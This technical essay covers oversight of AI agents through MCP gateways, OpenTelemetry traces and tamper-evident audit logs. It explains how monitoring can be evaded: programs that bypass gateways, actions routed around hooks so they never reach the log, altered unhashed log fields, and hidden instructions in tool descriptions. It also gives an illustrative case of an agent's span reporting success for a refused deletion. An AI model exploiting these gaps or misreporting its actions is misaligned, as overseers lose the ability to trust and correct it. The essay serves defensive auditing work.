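In November 2025 Anthropic described a way of using MCP in which the agent writes a program that calls the tools (*Code execution with MCP*). The host presents the servers' tools as files of code. The agent opens the files it needs, imports them into its program, and runs the program in a separate environment. In Anthropic's example, a program fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a record in Salesforce. The program passes the transcript directly from one tool to the other, whereas with ordinary tool calls the transcript would pass through the model twice, once as a result and once as an argument.

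This makes the gateway's record the most detailed. Suppose the customer script from the previous section fetched its 200 balances through an MCP tool called `get_balance` and sent the total through another called `send_report`. An adapter that monitors the framework's tool calls would still log one call to `run_python`, but the gateway would log 201 calls with their arguments and results. The gateway could also enforce rules that the adapter can't. A limit of ten calls would stop the script at the tenth customer, and a scan for Social Security numbers could block a result before it reached the program.

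The gateway's record still doesn't contain the program, so an investigator would have to work out from the arguments of `send_report` whether the script had sent one total or 200 balances. The program can also save intermediate results and reusable functions as files in its own environment without making an MCP request, and these files may serve as memory for later work. If the environment allows direct web connections, the program can bypass the gateway.

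A `tools/list` response shows what a server offered, and a simple host passes all of it to the model. If the tool descriptions are stored as files and the agent opens only some of them, the response no longer shows which ones the model read. That could matter if one description contained a hidden instruction.

Anthropic also suggested that the MCP client could replace personal data with placeholders before the model sees it, then restore the real values when the program passes them to another tool. The traffic would contain real names and telephone numbers even though the conversation contained placeholders, so a company that logged the traffic in full would store the data it had kept from the model.

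### Logging and trace context

MCP's Logging feature, which lets a server send messages such as "connection failed" to the client, was a poor basis for an audit even when it was current. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows the server to send these messages only if the client's request asks for them, and even then the server may send none. The messages must not contain personal information.

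The July release deprecated Logging, so new software shouldn't adopt it. The first version released on or after 28 July 2027 is the earliest that could drop it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). Developers are meant to use an ordinary error log or OpenTelemetry instead. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal to deprecate Logging, these tools were mature and better suited to the job, and the feature added work for everyone who implemented the protocol.

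One provision of the specification recommends that clients log tool usage "for audit purposes". The recommendation isn't binding, and the specification doesn't list the fields such a log should have.

The rules for tracing are more definite. A trace context is a short piece of data that travels with a request so that programs can attach their spans to the same trace. Its main field, `traceparent`, identifies the trace and the span that made the request. A Model Context Protocol proposal, now final, fixes the names of this field and two others and puts the fields in `_meta`, the part of a message reserved for metadata. The proposal follows OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP, which already specified that location.

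The proposal covers only what happens when software sends a trace context, and no rule requires software to send one. The official software kits differ in how much they do:

- The Python kit traces every message with OpenTelemetry by default, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python.
- The Ruby kit delivers the fields intact but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system, as Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains.
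- The new TypeScript kit keeps using the 2025 version of the protocol unless the developer opts in to the July release, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

Trace context matters more since July because the same release removed sessions. Under the previous version, a server could issue a session identifier that the client repeated in every later request, so a gateway could group calls without a tracing system. Now, a server that needs to remember something between calls returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket's number, and the model supplies it as an argument next time. Some links are easier to see than before because the identifier is in the arguments. But if the payments agent looks up one supplier and then changes another, trace context may be the only thing linking the two calls.

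### Who made the call

A client should give its name and version with each request, but these are self-reported and identify the software rather than the agent. If the intake and payments agents run in the same host, both might appear as `supplier-host`.

An access token is better evidence. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client obtains a token for one particular server, usually after a person approves the connection, and includes it in every HTTP request. The server must check that the token was issued for that server. An investigator with the token issuer's records may be able to trace a call to the employee who approved the connection.

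However, authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only HTTP. A local server that uses stdio takes its credentials from its environment. A server also cannot forward the employee's token to another service. The supplier server needs a separate credential to call the bank's system, and the bank's log may identify only the server.

The token also doesn't show which agent was acting. In August 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged that authorisation still assumed a person would approve access in a browser, although many callers were now agents acting for absent users or passing narrower authority to sub-agents. Their plans include a standard way for servers to recognise such agents. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, according to the protocol's roadmap as updated in November. Until then, if the intake and payments agents use the same employee's token,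 the gateway can't tell from it which one changed the account.

### Does MCP lack tracing and logging standards?

In a September 2026 article, *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, the software engineer Kapil Duraphe asked whether a company could find out what an agent had done wrong and who had authorised it. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, published the article with a summary saying that MCP "lacks built-in tracing and logging standards". Duraphe praised a recent extension that lets an IT department grant or withdraw an agent's access to a system much as it would an employee's, through the company's existing identity provider, which manages employees' accounts.

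The criticism of MCP's logging is sound. The maintainers are retiring the protocol's only logging feature without replacing it, and the recommendation to log tool usage doesn't define what a record is. The US National Security Agency had raised a related concern in May, when its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) described gaps that organisations must address before relying on MCP in security-critical settings. TechInformed reported that limited audit logging was among the risks the document listed.

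Duraphe's criticism of tracing is overstated, because the July release had standardised the names and location of trace context two months before the article appeared. The criticism is easier to defend if "built-in" means compulsory, since a developer can follow every binding rule in the protocol and still send no trace context. MCP also doesn't require companies to keep the records that trace context would link.

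There is a reasonable case for leaving audit records out of the core protocol. A hobbyist's weather server doesn't need them, and a company can keep detailed logs of web traffic even though HTTP has no audit format either. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers listed audit trails among the problems companies were running into. They expected to address most such needs through extensions, to avoid burdening other users. The November roadmap lists no work on audit trails.

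Relying on OpenTelemetry instead solves only part of the problem. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Nwodo and Garg (2026) argue that trace context links records but isn't itself an audit trail, because companies usually sample traces and soon delete them. They recommend that each request also produce a durable record that includes the trace identifier and shows who did what, for whom and under which policy decision. A gateway should write such a record for every call it refuses, since the server never receives those calls and so can't log them. Without a shared format, though, two vendors' gateways may store the same kind of refusal under different field names, and the company will then need adapters for its gateways as well as its agents.

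### Joining the agent's record to the gateway's

Daniel Oh's DZone tutorial, *Part 3*, shows the problem that trace context is meant to solve. A user asks an agent to investigate a customer's problem. The agent lists the available tools, looks up the customer and learns their region, then fetches that region's logs. In an ordinary access log, these three requests look unrelated. (Oh counts four, but the fourth step is the model writing its summary, which needs no MCP request.) The tutorial solves this by having both the gateway and the tool server create spans and send them to one tracing system.

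The gateway can link its own span to the server's without the agent's help, but it can link one request to the next only if the agent sends the same trace identifier with both. Some frameworks do this. Strands Agents, for example, adds the current trace context to the metadata of its MCP requests.

In an illustrative example from the Kubernetes proposal for agent networking, an agent tries to delete a customer's data. The agent's span names the tool and has the status "OK". In the same trace, the gateway's span shows that the gateway refused the request because no rule allowed it. An overseer with only the agent's record could think the deletion had succeeded. The example isn't evidence that real agents misreport refusals, but it shows how the gateway's record can correct the agent's.

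The link in the same example could easily break. The example carries `traceparent` in an HTTP header, while MCP's convention puts it in the message's metadata, so a gateway that checks only the header would start a new trace for an agent that used only the metadata. MCP's developers have also proposed copying metadata values into headers. The Kubernetes example also relies on a session identifier, which MCP no longer has.

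A joined trace shows an overseer the order of events and, if the agent's framework recorded them, the messages that led to a call. It doesn't include anything that neither side recorded.

### The case for watching the protocol

A gateway's main advantage is that it works without special support from the framework. A company that buys a closed agent from a vendor may have no hook for an adapter, but it can still require the agent to reach company tools through the gateway. Framework updates are also less likely to break the record, because the gateway depends on the protocol rather than the names of a framework's internal methods. LangGraph and AutoGen agents that call `update_bank_account` send the same kind of request, so the company doesn't need to translate their different native events.

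A gateway can also support a stronger claim of completeness than most adapters can. If the supplier server accepts connections only from the gateway, and the gateway logs every request, then the log contains every call made to that server, including calls from scripts and from agents that the security team didn't know about. But the log is complete only for that server. An agent may have many other ways to act, and the log doesn't show how much of its work went through MCP.

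The gateway also shouldn't rely on everything it receives. Nwodo and Garg treat the method and tool name in the headers as hints from the client that are good enough for a first filter. The server must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, and they recommend investigating any mismatch as a possible attack. They also say the server should check each action against the real arguments, because permission to use `update_bank_account` shouldn't mean permission to change every supplier.

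In the original supplier example, `update_supplier.py` wrote straight to the supplier list, so a gateway would have recorded nothing. To get a record, the company would have to remove the script's direct access and make it call `update_bank_account` instead. The log would then contain the fraudster's account number, which the adapter's record lacked, but it would still not contain the instruction to telephone first.

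## What telemetry standards have delivered and where they fall short

A company can combine the records from its adapters, gateways and operating systems only if they describe the same things in the same way. OpenTelemetry's transport protocol, OTLP, lets any compatible program send traces to any compatible monitoring tool, and its semantic conventions give the fields in those traces agreed names and meanings. Code that turns a program's activity into telemetry, such as an adapter, is called instrumentation. OpenTelemetry (2026) explained in September that instrumentation written separately for different libraries and languages should still record a web request in the same way.

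### What a shared format makes possible

In October 2026 Anthropic began exporting traces in this format from the Claude Platform, its service for developers building software with its models. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), every agent turn, model call and tool use arrives in the customer's monitoring tool with its timing, token counts and identifiers. The export is in public beta and follows OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, as does Microsoft's Agent Framework. If the company in the supplier example ran its intake agent on the Claude Platform and its payments agent on Agent Framework, one search for `gen_ai.tool.name = "run_script"` would cover both agents, as long as both recorded the tool's name.

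A trace can also continue beyond the agent. If a tool call fails because the supplier database is down, the agent's record may show only that the tool returned an error, but a monitoring tool that also receives the database's telemetry can show which service failed. Foxglove, which is building agents that help robotics teams debug their robots, uses Anthropic's export to study its agents' interactions alongside data on how people use its product.

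Anthropic named twelve monitoring products that can receive the traces, and any other tool that accepts OTLP can too. *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reports that Anthropic added another destination in November, MLflow from the data company Databricks. A customer who wants to change monitoring vendors can send the traces to a new address without rewriting the agents, though moving old traces and rebuilding dashboards would still take work.

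Shared field names let security teams write fewer detection rules. Suppose a team wants an alert whenever one agent reads an outside web page and any agent later changes a bank account in the same trace. If the company uses five frameworks, each with its own field names, either step could happen in any of them, so the team has 25 combinations to cover. If the frameworks share field names and the company's developers have agreed on tool names, one rule is enough.

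Anthropic recommends reviewing an agent's traces and widening its access as it proves reliable. This is good advice if the traces include the behaviour that would make an overseer refuse to widen access. An agent that sometimes saves false notes to memory could look reliable for months if its traces don't record memory writes.

### Comparing nine frameworks

A common format also makes it easier to compare agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, describe A2E, which runs agents from nine frameworks on 23 benchmarks and records them all in the same way. If developers had to connect each framework to each benchmark separately, they would need 9 × 23 = 207 pieces of code. A2E has one adapter for each framework and one for each benchmark, or 32 in total. (Support for a framework and a benchmark doesn't mean that anyone has tested that pair from start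 to finish, as the researchers acknowledge.)

A2E's monitoring code attaches to points that each framework already provides and translates what happens there into a few main kinds of span: agent, chain (a sequence of steps), model call, tool and skill. Evaluation software then reads the stored traces and calculates measures such as the number of tool calls and the completeness of the agent's plan. Researchers can later apply new measures to the stored traces without running the agents again.

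The next table gives the lowest and highest scores among the nine frameworks on three benchmarks. In each row, every framework used the same model.

| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA, web research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% (AutoGen) | 58.1% (Google ADK) |
| τ-bench, conversations with tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.3% (CrewAI) | 84.7% (Claude SDK) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.0% (Google ADK and Claude SDK) | 76.5% (smolagents) |
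| DeepSearchQA, web research | GLM-5.3 | 5.8% (LlamaIndex) | 38.5% (smolagents) |

The choice of framework hardly mattered for web research with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mattered a great deal for conversations with tools. In the last row, four frameworks scored above 33% and the other five scored below 13%. The gap could mean that those five frameworks suit GLM-5.3 badly or that their adapters handle its output badly. The scores aren't enough to tell which, but reading the traces might be.

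Traces can show that runs with the same scores failed for different reasons. In one example, agents on Google ADK and LangGraph, both using GPT-5.6 Sol, had to make an old Python package work with a newer version of the numerical library NumPy. Both scored zero for correctness and task completion. The ADK agent made six calls to inspect the code and then stopped. The LangGraph agent took 22 steps. It repaired the package, installed it and confirmed that an example worked, but ran out of time before the final tests. A developer would fix these two failures in quite different ways.

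The same case shows how scores that look comparable can mislead. On a measure of valid tool use, the ADK agent scored 1.0 because all six of its calls were valid, although none did any of the required work. The LangGraph agent scored zero because its last call was malformed. An overseer who saw only these scores would think the ADK agent had done better.

Missing records can also distort the comparison. The τ-bench scores cover only runs whose trajectories A2E marked as OK. If a framework's failed runs were more likely to produce a bad record, leaving them out would raise its score. Each task record includes the framework's raw output, so a researcher can check it when the translated version looks wrong.

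### The alternative to a standard

Without conventions for AI, ordinary instrumentation might record only that a program sent a request to `api.openai.com` and received a reply in 1.4 seconds. An overseer couldn't tell which model the program used, how many tokens it consumed or what tool call the reply contained. Frameworks with their own logging record more, but each in its own way. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* called this situation fragmented, with some frameworks having built-in instrumentation and others depending on outside tools. OpenTelemetry wanted a standard partly to keep customers from being locked in to one vendor's format.

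Software that accepts telemetry from many sources still has to deal with the old formats. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a product that collects agents' traces, lists seven fields that may hold a user's identity, including `user.id`, `enduser.id`, `langfuse.user.id` and `langsmith.metadata.user_id`. An investigator who searches only `user.id` for everything agents did for one employee could miss records that hold the identity in another field, and the search would still return results, with no sign that any were missing.

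An imperfect standard is much better than none. It is easier for an overseer to adjust for a known gap in one schema than to learn the gaps in five different logs, and without a standard some agents would have no useful log at all.

### Slow progress towards a stable standard

OpenTelemetry formed its working group for generative AI in April 2024. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) points out that everything in the group's repository still had the status "Development" in early December, 32 months later. The names of the fields can therefore still change.

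In *OTel Isn't Going Well (And I Made A Spreadsheet About It)*, the software engineer Mathew Duggan (2026) examined whether the wider OpenTelemetry project is really slow or only seems so. Duggan ran a script over 24 months of activity in code repositories, filtered out known bots, and counted how many people wrote changes, merged them and closed issues. Duggan compared OpenTelemetry with Envoy and Prometheus, which belong to the same foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Envoy had many people who could step in if someone left, while two people did far too much of the work on OpenTelemetry's code for PHP.

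Duggan attributes the delays to three problems that make each other worse. OpenTelemetry tries to cover a huge number of languages and frameworks with few maintainers. It also treats each feature as either experimental or stable. Contributors expect a stable feature to stay the same forever, so they have good reason to keep arguing about possible problems before they approve a feature.

The data support the claim about maintainers better than they support the other claims. They show who did the work on PHP, but not why an argument about a convention took months, and the generative AI group doesn't write its conventions in the PHP code. Duggan calls the script "hacky" and published the raw data so others could look for mistakes. OpenTelemetry also finished other work in 2026, including version 1.0 of its eBPF instrumentation, so the project can produce stable releases. Still, Duggan's explanation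 fits the AI conventions well, because new kinds of agent keep appearing and give reviewers more possible problems to argue about.

There is also an argument for waiting, because a premature standard can leave a gap in every product that follows it. If OpenTelemetry had declared its AI conventions stable at the end of 2025, the stable version would have lacked memory operations, which the group added in 2026.

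But the long development period has left several versions in use at once. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose instrumentation follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old fields by default, and to emit the new ones only when an operator opts in. This protects existing dashboards from sudden changes, but it also means two copies of the same software can use different names for the same field. For example, OpenClaw stores the model's provider in `gen_ai.system` by default, but in `gen_ai.provider.name` if the operator has chosen the latest conventions.

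Even the newer names are changing. OpenTelemetry's April document uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens` for tokens that a model provider adds to its cache, while Holloran's December guide uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. A dashboard that reads only one of these fields will miss data recorded under the other. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that when an update renames a field, a dashboard may lose part of its data without reporting an error. Fngi recommends treating field names as a versioned contract, converting them to one set of names before export, and regularly checking dashboards for missing data.

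### Two vocabularies in one format

A2E uses OpenInference instead of OpenTelemetry's own vocabulary for AI. OpenInference is an open-source set of conventions and instrumentation that has described model calls and agents for longer than any comparable set. It works with OpenTelemetry's spans, and any tool that accepts OTLP can store the result. The two projects therefore share a transport but use different names, as the next table shows.

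| Information | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `openinference.span.kind` |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` | `llm.model_name` |
| Input tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `llm.token_count.prompt` |
| Text of prompts | recorded only if the operator turns it on | recorded unless the operator turns it off |

A company could send Claude Platform traces and OpenInference traces to the same database and still need two queries to count its model calls. Converting one vocabulary to the other is easy where both have a field for the same thing, but harder for types of operation. OpenInference's `CHAIN` can cover almost any step that connects other steps, and OpenTelemetry has no exact equivalent, so whoever writes the conversion has to choose a label.

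The last row of the table matters most for oversight. If a company uses the default settings of both, an investigator may find full conversations for some agents and none for others, regardless of how sensitive or risky each agent's work was.

"OpenTelemetry support" can therefore mean that a product uses the transport, the vocabulary or both, and products from one company can differ. Claude Platform traces already follow the AI conventions, according to Honeycomb, which sells a monitoring service. Claude Code sends its telemetry over the same protocol and uses many of the standard fields, but it names its spans `claude_code.*` and leaves out agents' names and the standard token fields. Honeycomb rewrites the spans in OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives telemetry, changes or filters it, and passes it on. This adds a second translation, which Honeycomb has to update whenever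 Claude Code's field names change.

Honeycomb found that PydanticAI's automatic instrumentation followed version 1.37 of the conventions but covered only some of the basic fields. Buyers comparing agents should therefore ask which version each product follows and which fields it fills in.

### One field with two meanings

Fields with the same name can measure different things, as token counts show. A token is a short piece of text, and providers charge by the token. They also cache recent input to avoid reprocessing it, and usually charge less for cached tokens. Under OpenTelemetry's convention, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should include cached tokens. OpenAI's count includes them, as Holloran explains, but Anthropic's `input_tokens` counts only uncached tokens and reports the others separately.

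Suppose two agents each send 10,000 tokens to a model, of which 9,000 are already in the provider's cache.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's input count | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Cached tokens | 9,000, included above | 9,000, not included above |
| Correct value for the common field | 10,000 | 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000 |

If the instrumentation copies each provider's input count into the common field, the Anthropic agent appears to have read a tenth as much text as the OpenAI agent. A rule that flags any call with more than 5,000 input tokens, perhaps to catch an agent reading far more than its task requires, would flag only the OpenAI agent.

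The mistake can also make costs wrong. Suppose both providers charge $5 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. The usual formula subtracts the cached tokens from the total, charges full price for the rest, and adds the cached tokens at the discounted price. Either call should cost 1,000 × $0.000005 + 9,000 × $0.0000005 = $0.0095. With the uncorrected Anthropic count, the formula subtracts 9,000 from 1,000 and gives a cost of −$0.0355. Someone would probably notice a negative cost, but the error is harder to notice when the result is positive.

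Now suppose only 4,000 of the 10,000 tokens were in the cache. The true cost is $0.032. The uncorrected count is 6,000, so the formula gives $0.012, which looks plausible but is 62.5% too low.

Good instrumentation fixes this by adding together Anthropic's separate counts of uncached tokens, tokens read from the cache and tokens written to it. An analyst can't always make the correction afterwards. Suppose a stored Anthropic record has 12,000 input tokens and 9,000 tokens read from the cache. The agent sent 12,000 tokens if the instrumentation had already corrected the count, and 21,000 if it hadn't. The schema stores the same record in both cases, so the analyst can't tell which total is right without knowing which version of the instrumentation produced the record and how that version counted.

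Token counts also affect comparisons between frameworks. A2E ranks frameworks by weighing their success against the tokens they use, and on DeepSearchQA token use varied nearly tenfold. Such a ranking is fair only if every adapter counts cached tokens the same way.

The provider field has a similar weakness. Several companies offer models through the same programming interface as OpenAI, so OpenTelemetry asks only that instrumentation fill in `gen_ai.provider.name` as accurately as it can. A trace may therefore name OpenAI when another company ran the model. The server's address would be better evidence for a security team that needs to know where customers' data went.

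### Why prompts and tool arguments are optional

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, replies and tool arguments by default because they are often large and sensitive. Holloran adds that the text can exceed monitoring tools' size limit for a single field, and that a company may restrict access to its monitoring service less strictly than to its main database. An employee who isn't allowed to open customers' records might be able to read them in a trace.

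Cost is another reason to filter telemetry. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes a coding agent's telemetry as "a wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to understand. The Collector can filter the text before a company pays to store it, but this may discard something an investigator later needs.

These are good reasons not to record everything for every agent, but leaving content out can remove even basic facts. In the telemetry of Cowork, another Anthropic product, skills and plugins from other companies appear under a placeholder name unless the operator captures tool details. If a security team learned that one of these plugins was stealing data, it couldn't use the default records to find out who had used it. Plugin names are much less sensitive than prompt text, and the team might have wanted the names without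 the prompts.

Anthropic made a different choice for its add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook. When a customer sets up its own collector, Anthropic sends the collector prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses. The customer decides how long to keep the data and how to encrypt it, and can pass it to its security software. Sending full content is easier to justify when it goes to a system that the customer has secured for the purpose.

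Turning on content capture is also needlessly complicated because the setting's name varies. Redpanda's documentation calls it `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, while Holloran's guide leaves out the word `MESSAGE`. According to the monitoring company Coralogix, a widely available instrumentation package for Anthropic's models uses a third name, `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT`. An operator who changes only one setting may get no text from some agents or store text the company meant to exclude.

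Even with the right setting, the text may arrive in the wrong form. Some models return a reply as a list of blocks rather than a single piece of text. Redpanda warns that instrumentation may copy the list unchanged into a field where the conventions expect text. A rule that searches that field for a bank account number could then fail to find one that is there.

### What an empty dashboard means

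An empty dashboard, like a blank in a log, may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026), events pass through several services on their way to storage, and one transfer silently drops some of them. Every service is running and error rates stay low, but the person using the stored data sees only some of the events.

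The error rate doesn't reveal whether records have been lost. Suppose agents make 1,000 tool calls and 20 of them fail, an error rate of 2%. If the transfer drops 300 calls at random, the dashboard will contain 700 calls and about 14 failures, which is still about 2%. If the transfer drops only very large records, and failed calls produce large records because they include long error messages, the rate on the dashboard will fall even though the agents fail just as often.

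Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Troubleshooting* lists four places where telemetry can disappear: the application, the software kit that prepares its spans, the Collector, and the tool that stores the data. Each can drop telemetry without an error message, so Uptrace recommends checking them in order. Even when the settings on the agent's own machine look correct, a central configuration can turn off instrumentation for particular libraries or stop traces altogether, according to Elastic's *No application-level telemetry visible in Kibana*.

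Operators can detect many of these failures by counting records at each stage and comparing the totals. They can also run a test agent that makes one known tool call every ten minutes, and raise an alarm if the call doesn't appear. Both methods test the path from the hook to the dashboard, so they don't help with an action that no hook observed. For example, the test call would still arrive on time while the AutoGen intake agent wrote notes to memory without leaving a record.

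### Agents that write instrumentation

Someone has to write and maintain instrumentation for every framework, and OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), published in November, describes the process:

1. A team of agents inspects the framework, looking for places where instrumentation can attach.
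2. The agents propose a plan for translating the framework's operations into the AI conventions.
3. They write the code.
4. They use OpenTelemetry's tool Weaver to check the telemetry it produces against the conventions.
5. Engineers review the plan and the finished code.

If this works well, it could ease the shortage of maintainers that Duggan described. More frameworks would have instrumentation, and updates could follow soon after a framework changed. Engineers would still have to review the results, so a small group of maintainers could remain a bottleneck.

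Passing the check in step 4 is useful evidence that the telemetry has the right names and types, but it can't show that nothing is missing. Suppose a test run produces 100 spans that all follow the conventions. If the instrumentation had failed to record 30 of them, the other 70 would still pass, because the check examines each span separately. It would pass any subset of a correct record, even an empty one.

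A stricter checker could list every operation in the conventions that never appeared during the test. An engineer could then see, for example, that a framework produced no memory spans, and investigate why. But the spans might be missing because the framework has no memory or because the test didn't use it. The checker also can't check for information that the conventions don't define, such as the purpose of a handoff.

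A value can also be valid but wrong. The uncorrected count of 1,000 tokens is a valid whole number, and the CrewAI instrumentation that would have marked every memory as belonging to a single `agent` used a permitted value. Both could pass a check of names and types and still mislead an overseer.

To test for missing events, developers need a record of what the agent did that doesn't come from the instrumentation. They could write a test agent that saves ten notes, makes five handoffs and runs three scripts, then compare those counts with the trace. The test should save some notes through tools and others directly from the application's code. The people or agents who wrote the instrumentation shouldn't design this test alone, because if they overlooked a way of saving notes in the instrumentation, they would probably overlook it in the test too.

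## Audit logs: tamper evidence, completeness and legal duties

An audit log must outlast ordinary telemetry, and an overseer may need to rely on it when the agents' operators have something to hide. Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* tells users of the Agent Governance Toolkit to record every agent action in a tamper-proof log, because every auditor will ask, "What exactly did this agent do, and who authorised it?"

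An audit log needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that an overseer can detect later changes to it, and complete, meaning that it contains every relevant event. Cryptography can provide tamper evidence, but it cannot reveal an event that was never logged.

### How a hash-linked log detects changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the function Microsoft requires, always produces 256 bits, and changing one digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

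In a hash-linked log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash of the entry before it. If entry i has content eᵢ and hash hᵢ, then

hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

For the AutoGen version of the supplier example, the log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intake calls `fetch_page` | empty | h₁ |
| 2 | intake hands the case to payments | h₁ | h₂ |
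| 3 | payments calls `run_script` | h₂ | h₃ |

Suppose an insider later edits entry 1 to hide the address of the web page. A verifier recalculates h₁ and finds that it no longer matches the stored value. The insider could replace the stored h₁ too, but entry 2 contains the old h₁, so they would also have to replace h₂ and then h₃.

An insider who controls the whole log can alter it and rebuild the hash chain to match. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires each hash to take less than 100 microseconds, and at that speed rebuilding a chain of a million entries takes under two minutes. The insider could also delete the last 50 entries, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. To detect either change, someone has to keep a recent hash where the insider can't alter it.

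The toolkit has a component that could help, which stores the final hash of a session's file changes and the number of changes. It is designed to send this summary to an outside service, but in the public preview the summary stays on the local system. Another option is a digital signature. In IETF's *AIVS* (2026), a draft format for audit records, software signs a hash of the whole session with a private key. This stops an insider who doesn't have the key, but a company that holds its own key can still rewrite its log and sign it again.

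Microsoft also arranges the entries' hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains at the top. An auditor who has the top hash can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes. However, the auditor can't use the tree to prove that an action never happened.

### A valid log with a missing event

The three entries in the table form an unbroken chain, but the two agents took four actions. The intake agent's own code also saved the note containing the fraudster's account number to memory, and no hook recorded it. The log would pass verification with or without that event, because a verifier checks the log only against itself.

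This gives a dishonest agent or operator an easier option than tampering. They would have to defeat the hashes to change an entry, but they can keep an event out of the log by using a route that the adapter doesn't monitor. A log can also be complete but have no tamper evidence, for example if it is kept in a spreadsheet that anyone can edit.

Microsoft's specification requires both properties. It requires the toolkit to audit all governance-relevant actions and argues that an agent can't evade the log, because authorising an action always leaves a record. That argument covers only actions that go through authorisation. In the sequence Microsoft published in May 2026, the policy check comes first and the audit log last, so an action that bypasses the check isn't logged.

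The specification also proposes to find gaps by looking for missing numbers in sequential entry identifiers, but it defines those identifiers as random strings, which have no order in which a gap could appear. The toolkit does number each turn's file changes in sequence. Sequential entry numbers would help by exposing an entry that disappeared after it was numbered, but they would not expose the loss of the intake agent's note, which never got a number.

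### What an entry must contain

The specification is a draft, labelled version 1.0 and dated 17 May 2025. It was still the current version in the toolkit's documentation in June 2026, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a later one since. A basic audit entry must include the time, event type, agent, action and decision. It can also include a reason, the time taken to decide and free-form metadata.

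For the payments agent's script, a valid entry could therefore contain only a time, `governance_decision`, `payments`, `execute_tool:run_script` and `allow`. An auditor could tell from this which agent ran a script and that a policy permitted it, but not which script it was or who asked for it.

A newer format for governance events has twelve kinds:

- policy checks and policy violations
- blocked tool calls
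- prompt injection (hidden instructions in the agent's input), poisoned MCP tools and forbidden content
- verified and rejected identities
- access to resources
- requests for human review
- checkpoints and anomalies

Most of these describe what the governance layer did or detected. None is specific to memory writes, handoffs or code execution, so the log would probably record any of those actions, when permitted, as `POLICY_CHECK`. Microsoft does have a separate violation category for memory that contains a forbidden pattern. The log can therefore identify a rejected note as a memory violation, but it has no specific label for a fraudulent note that passes.

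Implementers may add their own kinds, with a vendor prefix, and put extra details in a field called `attributes`. If a company defined `ACME_MEMORY_WRITE`, for example, its own investigators could use it immediately, but another vendor's dashboard would need a new rule, as with any private extension.

Details can also be lost when the toolkit's bridge converts newer events into the older basic entries so that existing storage keeps working. The newer event has 18 fields, and Microsoft lists seven that the bridge maps: the event's identifier, its kind, the agent, the action, the decision, the reason and the time taken. The list leaves out the resource, the trace and session identifiers, and all the extra attributes.

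Suppose an agent reads 200 different customers' files, and each event has the action `read`, with the file's name in the resource field. The list of what the bridge must copy omits that field, so the resulting entries would be the same, apart from identifiers and timings, if the agent had read one customer's file 200 times. An implementation may well copy more than the list requires. Any working bridge must already do so, because the list also omits the time of the event, which the older entry needs.

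The toolkit's fuller entry format, for systems with several agents, has fields for the resource, the receiving agent and the result. The result field, `outcome`, is optional and defaults to `success`. If `update_supplier.py` crashed before it changed anything, and the adapter reported the call but not the result, the log would record a success and the hash would protect that false entry from undetected changes.

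### Fields that the hash leaves unprotected

The hash covers nine fields of the fuller entry, including the previous hash. Anyone who can write to the log can change the remaining fields without breaking the hash chain.

| Information in the fuller entry | Covered by the version 1.0 hash? |
|---|---|
| Event type, acting agent, action, resource, extra data, outcome | yes |
| Approver, policy version, hash of the arguments, start and finish times | no, but promised for version 1.1 |
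| Receiving agent | no |
| Policy decision and the rule that matched | no |
| Trace and session identifiers | no |

The second row matters because an auditor wants to know who authorised an action. An insider could replace the approver's name with a colleague's, and the chain would still pass verification. Microsoft warns implementers not to rely on these fields to detect tampering, and explains that it left the hash unchanged so that older logs would still verify.

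The specification has no such warning about the last three rows, and the promised extension doesn't include them. Someone could change the recipient of a handoff from payments to another agent, or a policy decision from `deny` to `allow`, undetected. Yet the specification also requires verification to detect any change to a past entry. Until Microsoft resolves the contradiction, an adapter can protect these details by also copying them into the extra data, which the hash covers.

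An investigator can use the hash of the arguments to confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but the hash doesn't contain the arguments themselves. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, an ordinary computer can recover it by trying all 100 million possibilities, but a long message has too many possibilities to try.

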